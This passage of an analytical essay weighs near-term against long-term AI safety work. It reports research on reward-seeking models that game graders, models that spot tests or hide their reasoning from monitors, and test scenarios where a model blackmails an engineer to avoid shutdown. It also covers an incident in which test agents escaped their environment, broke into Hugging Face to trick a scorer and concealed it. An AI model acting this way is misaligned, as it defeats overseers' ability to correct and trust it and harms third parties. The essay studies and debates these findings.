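Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their view, engineers can learn from their mistakes while AI is too weak to overpower humanity, but once it is strong enough, a serious mistake may kill everyone. Engineers therefore have to test their methods on weaker systems, and those methods must then work the first time on a system that could overpower humanity.

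The argument holds even if AI systems become more capable gradually. Suppose a cashier has never stolen anything while the manager was in the shop. An honest cashier would have that record, but so would one who is waiting for the manager to go on holiday, and ten more years of supervised work would not distinguish them. The change that matters is the manager's absence, which could come about gradually. For AI, the equivalent is the point at which people can no longer detect or undo what a system does.

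Taylor et al. (2016) proposed that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of a particular strategy. A hidden monitor fails this test if it works only because the model is unaware of it. A program that cuts off an agent's access to a bank account does better, though it still depends on the agent not finding another way into the account.

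People who hold this view don't necessarily think badly of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes a similar position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for what is coming.

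The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides agree on much of what should happen before the critical point. Both expect models to misbehave in small ways and developers to fix much of it, but they disagree about how much the fixes achieve. If continuity holds, a method that works on one generation should usually work on the next, perhaps with some adjustment, and test results should predict behaviour in use. If the pessimists are right, test results may improve while the underlying fault remains or grows, and methods should begin to fail as models get better at recognising when they are being watched. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* predicts that it will be difficult to know whether safety research has succeeded. Some of the two sides' predictions can still be checked on existing models.

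### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If a safety problem disappears as models become more capable, working on it now does not help prepare for those models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for such problems by measuring how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an increase in capability as progress on safety.

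They first gave each model a single capability score. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every model's results in a table *B*. They rescaled each column to have the same average and spread, then found the weighting of the benchmarks, PC₁, along which the models differed most. The score of model *i* is

capability*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

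This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With *m* models and no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*m*(*m*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 per cent, and reversed rankings give −100 per cent. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the correlation is 90 per cent.

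The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and they called any correlation below 40 per cent low.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts, used in research on overseeing advanced AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
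| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

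Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore report higher "safety" scores by training a bigger model, without changing its safety methods.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. Suppose a model always states confidence *c* and is right in a proportion *a* of cases. Its Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, is (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.17, while a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based on the first term alone.

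The results support part of each side's case. Knowledge of right and wrong seems to improve with capability, as does resistance to some older kinds of adversarial text. Flattery and dangerous knowledge also increased with capability, and resistance to jailbreaks did not improve. Hendrycks, who also worked on the benchmark study, had predicted in an earlier post with a co-author that greater capability would make it harder to keep models from seeking power. Ren and colleagues did find a correlation of −46.1 per cent between capability and avoiding power in text adventure games, although scores on that benchmark differed little between models.

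Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report these correlations for new benchmarks and concentrate on problems that larger models will still have. This resembles Christiano's advice about scalable methods, but they distrust abstract arguments about which problems will remain.

However, a correlation across models doesn't show what caused it. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would raise both scores. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were far weaker than those of late 2026, and none could have defeated its overseers. The study is a good guide to which benchmarks to distrust, but it can't show whether the remaining problems become different in kind at some higher level of capability.

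### Training that carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied whether safety training carries over to situations unlike those it covered. They did this after an earlier generation of models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers traced the failure mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, which was enough while people mostly used the models to chat, but not once the models worked as agents with tools. This was itself a small discontinuity, since a method stopped working when the models' abilities and uses changed, but Anthropic noticed the problem and could repair it.

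The obvious fix was to train on cases resembling the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model resisted temptation only lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Training on a very different data set worked as well as training on the large set of test-like examples, though the data set was 28 times smaller. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself has nothing to gain or lose. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description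 of how its models should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

Training on test-like cases improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

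In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories resembled the test. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Earlier training can therefore determine what a model learns from the same examples.

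These results are encouraging for the view that work on today's systems will carry over to later ones, but they concern new situations rather than more capable models. The experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when they applied the methods to larger models, but had no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

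Seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues described the best of many methods they tried, and several of the others did generalise poorly. But Lindsey's judgement suggests that the successful methods had not become a general solution by December 2026.

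Lindsey also describes a safeguard that is weakening as models improve. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something it shouldn't. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the reasoning is not scalable by Christiano's standard. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has responded by moving from a long-term effort to understand them fully towards work it expects to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams have found present uses for interpretability, which was once meant for future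 systems.

### Learning to please the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning can earn high scores from an automated grader either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

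Ordinary tests can do little to distinguish a well-aligned model from a reward-seeking one that recognises most tests. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be either. A well-aligned model passes each test 99 per cent of the time, and a reward-seeking one passes 98 per cent of the time. If the model passes 20 independent tests in a row, the developer should be only about 55 per cent confident that it is well aligned.

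Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish a model that acts on its developers' wishes from one that seeks reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that acts on its developers' wishes should do what the leadership prefers in both cases, while a reward-seeking model should do what the grader rewards.

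The grader's preference was not simply stated in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one example, a model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward this.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points.

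Later versions also increasingly followed what they believed the grader preferred in a more trivial choice, the style they used in 14 sets of coding tasks. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, additional training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

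This finding comes closer than the others discussed here to what the pessimists predict, because more training made the fault worse and ordinary tests would not necessarily reveal it. If such a model misbehaves and developers train it to stop, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. In that case, the training would give it no reason to behave well when no grader is present or the grader has no power over it.

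The figures support only limited conclusions. The versions tested had no safety training, so the result does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks, and the promise-breaking figures come from a single kind of task. The study can equally be read as evidence that work on today's systems helps prepare for more capable ones, since researchers measured a long-predicted problem in existing models, where they can look for a remedy.

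OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) gives some evidence that tests still work. Models that scored better on a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to behave better in real use. One might fear that models behave better when they suspect a test, but models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. However, OpenAI reports that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests.

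### When alignment decides a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it deceived more than earlier models and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

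Alignment, once treated mainly as a long-term concern, had become a condition of release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic then applied a similar condition earlier in development. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

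The shelving is a good example of the step-by-step correction that Leike describes. The company tested a model, judged it inadequate and released a different one. This would hardly reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because the process worked on a model that failed its tests, and a model better at recognising tests might have passed and been released.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that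 they could trick it.

The incident can be read as a case of poor security. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal points out that OpenAI had switched off its standard safeguards, given the agents some tasks that may have been impossible, and confined them badly. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher, also urged people to keep the incident in perspective in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026). OpenAI's report supports much of this reading because it shows that the company's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test.

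Others took the incident as a warning about misaligned AI. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that safety researchers had been predicting something like it for years. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, expects more such incidents and complains in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that companies treat these problems as an afterthought. On this view, the weak confinement explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to escape and to hide what they had done.

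The readings differ less than they appear to. The Breakthrough Journal essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea, but its own explanation is that training had rewarded undetected cheating and the agents then cheated in a new setting. That is misalignment in the sense used here, and it resembles the tendency Højmark and colleagues measured. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later went on sale, though with safeguards that were absent during the test.

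Better confinement should end the problem if it was only one of security. But if the agents had also learned to satisfy a scorer by any available means, confinement will keep them away from other companies' computers, and they will still cheat on work within their confined environment, where it may be harder to notice. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the ways of cheating it has observed, but that some still slip through as its models and training tasks become more advanced. It has tightened both confinement and monitoring, which makes sense in either case.

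The incident also shows that the case for continuity depends on people knowing when a failure has happened, since they can't learn from it otherwise. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

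## Which agenda should come first?

OpenAI could respond to both interpretations of the Hugging Face break-in at once. But a doctoral student, a small charity or a regulator with a fixed budget often has to choose between working on the problems of systems in use and the dangers of much more capable ones.

One agenda can come first because its subject matters more, or because an extra hour of work on it would achieve more. These two reasons can favour different agendas. Heart disease kills far more people than snakebite, but an extra £1,000 might save more lives if a clinic spent it on antivenom. Much of the argument over AI priorities doesn't separate the two reasons.

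### Working on what researchers can study

According to the argument from knowledge, researchers should work on the systems they have, because they make progress on a safety problem when they can observe it, try a remedy and see whether it worked. Nobody can do that with a superintelligence, since none exists. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars makes the same point.

Oren Etzioni still holds a similar view. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes his answer to the worry that future systems will resist being shut down: "We are very far away." He added that an escaped virus that kills millions is obviously more worth worrying about than an escaped AI that does so.

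The Mars comparison was more convincing in 2016. Researchers have since measured reward-seeking in existing models, and agents have broken out of a test environment, so researchers now have systems to study, even if none is a superintelligence. The comparison also depends on the problem growing slowly and visibly, so that settlers could start building more housing when the first dormitory filled up. People who fear losing control of AI think the first serious failure might leave nobody able to respond. If they are right, it would be a mistake to wait for the problem to appear.

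The argument from knowledge is better as advice about method. It favours work that researchers can test on present systems, which Christiano recommended to people worried about superintelligence, but it does not show that concerns about superintelligence should come second.

Etzioni's comparison with viruses works only if AI and viruses are separate dangers. Broad and Metz report fears that AI could help unskilled people make viruses, and Anthropic said that September that it had stopped several scientists whose research might have led to biological weapons. Broad and Metz also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in his 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of a pandemic causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 30. In the same book, he put the chance for AI that is not aligned with human values at 1 in 10. Both figures are estimates, but they show that someone can take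 viruses very seriously and still worry more about AI.

Other sceptics question where the fear came from. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, were developing these ideas there. He told Broad and Metz that too many people now fit every event into a story more than a decade old. An old belief can still be true, and people did predict reward hacking before they had seen much of it. But Korman's point weakens any appeal to the number of worried insiders, because people who took their estimate from the same few books provide much less evidence than the same number who reached it independently.

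### People AI has already harmed

Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail because a facial recognition system had wrongly identified him. The police were looking for someone who had stolen purses in a state Reid had never visited, according to The Boston Globe.

Cases like this are the basis of the argument from justice. AI systems already injure people who had no say in their use. Those who build and use them owe these people redress and owe others protection from the same harm. Neither should have to wait while experts prepare for a disaster that may never happen.

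Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued for putting present harms first in March 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru had led work on ethical AI at Google and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The institute's reply (DAIR, 2023) attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy it. The group wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. It agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which its members had proposed two years earlier, so the disagreement was largely about priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, whose work the letter had cited, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that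 some of us don't have".

Scientific American's examples of active harms include discrimination in housing and health care, fake pornography, and management software that underpays workers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has added AI agents. She told Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, that the way companies were building agents into operating systems was "very reckless". An agent that can read a user's Signal messages gives an attacker a way to read them too, however good the encryption. If a journalist installs such an agent, even a source who has avoided AI altogether could be exposed.

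By October 2026 Whittaker was dismissing predictions of extinction as unscientific. In an interview in Correio Braziliense, *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (2026), she cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by US intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had prepared a military response. Whittaker argued that nobody could call such a system superintelligent. She is right about the chatbot, but its failure is little evidence of what later systems will be able to do. If the report is accurate, the case supports a different conclusion of hers, that careless use of ordinary AI can put very large numbers of people at risk.

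The argument from justice applies most strongly to those who caused the harm or profit from it. The police who jailed Reid owe him something regardless of how likely human extinction is, but a charity that has harmed nobody has no such obligation and may reasonably ask where its money would do the most good. Extinction would also be an injustice to people who had no say, including those AI already harms most.

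A less severe problem still needs attention, though, even if a more severe one may come first. In 2023, CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he had not spoken up when Google fired Gebru in 2020. He answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI taking over. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, both fellows at the Center for AI Safety, criticised this answer in The Boston Globe. The center had just organised a public statement on the risk of extinction, and they thought people who shared Hinton's fears should avoid such talk.

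Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the case less combatively in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They accept that AI poses both current and long-term risks, but think arguing from extreme scenarios leads to worse regulation. They would start by making companies and governments accountable for the systems they use now.

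### Sincere but mistaken

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the study of agents' reliability, think the people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong. They took this view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Most other commentators thought either that the danger was real and close or that insiders were exaggerating it for their own benefit.

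In 2023, AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* disputed the pause letter's warnings. It accepted that AI threatened jobs and the quality of information, but not in the way the letter implied. A longer essay by the same writers, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone having to treat them as a separate species.

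They argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. In their view, AI mostly worsens existing dangers such as epidemics, hacking and the decline of institutions. Defences against those dangers work whichever model is involved, while aligning one company's model does nothing to stop an attacker who uses another. They also think governments spend far too little on such defences.

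Pandemics are Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for underspending. A 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think computer security is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in that field studies how one failure might set off others across the internet. They think even a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that swarms of agents might take over the internet is worth investigating.

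They therefore don't belong squarely in the near-term camp. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Others want to keep existing institutions as they are, and may resist driverless cars even where the cars are safer than human drivers.

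Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. Suppose AI designs promising drugs much faster than chemists can. Enthusiasts predict the end of most diseases, and doubters reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask which parts of a trial could safely be shorter. They also test whether AI can automate AI research, since many forecasts of sudden progress assume it will. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

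However, obstacles to adoption don't protect against attackers. A criminal can use a new AI system immediately, without having to retrain staff and satisfy regulators first as a hospital does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology), and base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

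That essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. Thompson argues that AI develops abilities even its makers did not expect, so governments may need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market. They reply that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into such measures, which will be more burdensome and less effective. Each side is right about some dangers. Backups, spare hospital beds and power stations that people can run by hand help with many shocks nobody foresaw, but a filter built to catch known attacks does little against a new kind.

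The view that resilience is neglected also needs qualifying. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". By comparison, preparing the whole world for pandemics would cost roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year, at $1 to $2 per person. But the $25 billion is a commitment rather than spending, and the more than 50 experts ITPro consulted could not agree on what resilience covers. For some, it means restoring a company's files after an AI agent deletes them, which would do little to help a country in an epidemic.

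RAND (2026) recommends resilience because experts disagree sharply about where AI is heading. That is a good reason to spend money on resilience under any forecast, but a weaker reason to put it first, since an AI able to outplan every human institution could presumably overcome those defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking depends on their judgement that such an AI is unlikely, which their opponents dispute.

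### A modest premium

Russell and colleagues made the mildest argument for long-term work in 2015, when they compared it to home insurance. People insure their homes against fire without expecting one. Similarly, if there is a non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive work, some research into keeping it beneficial is worth funding.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites two mistaken scientists as evidence that nobody should be sure the chance of human-level AI is negligible. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite. These examples are hand-picked, and early AI researchers who expected human-level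 machines within a generation were just as wrong in the other direction. Still, the examples show that an expert's confidence that something will never happen is a poor reason to ignore the risk.

The comparison with insurance justifies a budget for long-term research, but not, as people sometimes conclude, funding that research first. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning down in a given year, an average loss of £150 a year. The owner might sensibly pay £200 a year for insurance to avoid ruin, but not £20,000, because a premium has to bear some relation to the risk. Russell and colleagues used the comparison to support long-term research in addition to their short-term list.

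Research also differs from an insurance policy because it may not provide the promised protection, and nobody has tested it in the emergency it is meant for. Funding it makes sense if it is cheap and has a fair chance of working. The insurance argument is still the hardest of the long-term arguments to reject, and someone who thinks present systems deserve nine-tenths of the money could accept it.

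### The size of the stakes

Bostrom's argument supports giving extinction risk far more than modest priority. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all the lives that might have followed, and people can probably make it slightly less likely. If they should do whatever saves the most lives on average, even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else they could do.

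The arithmetic is easy to follow with made-up figures. Suppose a sum of money spent on the safety of present systems would save 100 lives, perhaps by making cars better at spotting pedestrians. If *N* is the number of people whom extinction would kill and Δ*p* is the amount by which the same money would lower its probability, then the money saves *N*Δ*p* lives on average. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the two uses of the money are equally good when

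Δ*p* = 100/8,000,000,000 = 0.0000000125

or 1.25 in 100 million. If the money lowers the risk by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, 80 times as many as the work on cars.

Many people find this persuasive because the required effect is so small. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, the money would have to remove only one eight-millionth of it. The calculation also leaves out future generations, so it does not depend on any disputed theory about what we owe them.

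In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if it stayed habitable for another billion years. If those people are counted, the money has to lower the risk by only one in 100 trillion to match the 100 lives.

Those who reject the argument first object that the benefit cannot be measured. Engineers can check whether new software makes a car hit fewer pedestrians, given enough miles, but there is no comparable test of whether a grant has changed the risk of extinction by 1.25 in 100 million. Under the formula used for driverless cars, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk was even that low would take about 240 million separate histories of the world, all free of extinction. There is only one history to observe, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

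The effect might also be zero, or negative. Suppose a project could either lower the risk by one in a million or raise it by the same amount, and *q* is the probability that it lowers it. On average it saves

(2*q* − 1) × 8,000 lives

If *q* is 51 per cent, the project saves 160 lives, which is more than the 100, but if *q* is 49 per cent, it loses 160. The decision therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in a guess that no experiment can check.

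Research that makes a model obey its users could quite plausibly increase the danger from AI, because it also makes the model easier to sell, which may bring more money into the race to build stronger models. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic joined that race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right about the result, a decision made for safety has increased the danger.

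Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a funder who refuses to estimate the effect, and so ignores extinction risk, is acting as if the effect were zero, which is also a guess, and that the figure of 100 lives is uncertain too.

But evidence about cars accumulates and corrects bad estimates, while an estimate of one in 100 trillion can go uncorrected indefinitely, and someone could claim an effect that small for almost any activity. The calculation is a good reason to take extinction seriously as a subject, but a poor way to choose between projects. Someone convinced by the stakes would do better to look for work with a measurable result along the way, such as training that makes a model seek reward less, and to be suspicious of projects whose only support is the size of *N*.

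### The warnings of late 2026

Coxon and others who called for urgent action in late 2026 argued mainly from dates and incentives. They were worried about people now alive.

Coxon, a mathematician by training, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* sets out his argument that the race between the leading companies forces them to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Meanwhile, he argues, their models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they can tell when they are being tested. If the race continues until the models can outwit people, people could permanently lose control of them. He therefore wants the companies to coordinate, and perhaps to stop improving their models' capabilities for a time.

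IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could at worst do a lot of damage by hacking. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His warning is a prediction of what competition will do, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Few people doubt that the companies are racing, and developers have reported that newer models are harder to monitor, but forecasts of when a model could outwit everyone differ by more than a decade.

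Coxon left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had little to gain by exaggerating the company's prospects. Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agreed that people at Anthropic really believe AI could kill everyone, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. This is strong evidence that they are sincere. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, it is weaker evidence that they are right, though people who train these models see things that outsiders cannot.

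Forbes Australia reported on talks by two better-known researchers, Christiano and Hinton, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. In an October essay, Yoshua Bengio, who is also a pioneer of neural networks and led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies.

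Christiano's warning is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can already measure whether a model acts to get a high score from its grader. The growth of reward-seeking in versions of o3 that had no safety training supports his account of the mechanism. It does not show that his figure of three years is right, or that a model that games its grading would go on to seize power.

If the warnings of an AI takeover within three years are right, the short deadline is a reason to work on preventing one first, whereas the size of the stakes alone is not. Nobody could correct a takeover afterwards, and a problem with a deadline can deserve attention before an equally important one without a deadline. If AI is still under control after 2029, those who moved money and staff because of the three-year forecast should be willing to move some back. They would be more convincing if they said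 now what evidence would lead them to do so.

### The case for refusing to choose

Some researchers think it is a mistake to argue about which agenda should come first. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called this a "false dichotomy" and argued that the two kinds of work drew on different donors and attracted different people, so one could grow without the other shrinking. Some problems also belong to both agendas. Research into why a small change to a picture fools a vision system may help with both today's cars and future agents, provided its methods still work on stronger systems.

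Krakovna wrote when few people worked on advanced AI, and the evidence on whether near-term and long-term work now compete needs separate treatment. Her point that the two share problems still holds. A customer needs to test an AI agent for cheating before trusting it with the accounts, and the same tests matter to anyone worried about an AI takeover. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh took a similar view in 2019.

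Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that surveillance, discrimination and any future threat to civilisation share a cause, which is that companies have an incentive to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. If so, a law that made companies prove their systems safe before release would help with all of these. The explanation fits Coxon's account of a race surprisingly well but fits other problems less well, since a publicly owned laboratory with no competitors could still build a system whose goals it had failed to specify.

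Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Suppose a government proposes requiring companies to report within three days whenever an agent acts outside its instructions. A civil rights lawyer wants the rule so that people like Reid can find out what happened to them. A researcher who fears a takeover wants early warning that people are losing control of AI. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing about superintelligence.

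Such agreements can fail when the parties have to settle the details. The lawyer may want every wrongful decision reported, and the researcher only those in which an agent evaded a control. If the regulator receives 50,000 reports a year and can read only 1,000, somebody has to decide which ones it reads first, and the lawyer and the researcher are again disagreeing about priorities.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommended separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Researchers can investigate whether an agent can disable its own monitor, but the answer does not settle whether a company talks about extinction to avoid a law on discrimination, or vice versa. Sætra and Danaher warned that if the two communities kept fighting, society might end up managing neither kind of risk. Their distinction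 would improve many of the exchanges described here, in which people attack a warning by questioning the motives or background of whoever gave it.

Members of both camps have sometimes cooperated. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same 2023 statement on AI harms. When she shared it, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson cited a working group's view that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

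### When somebody has to choose

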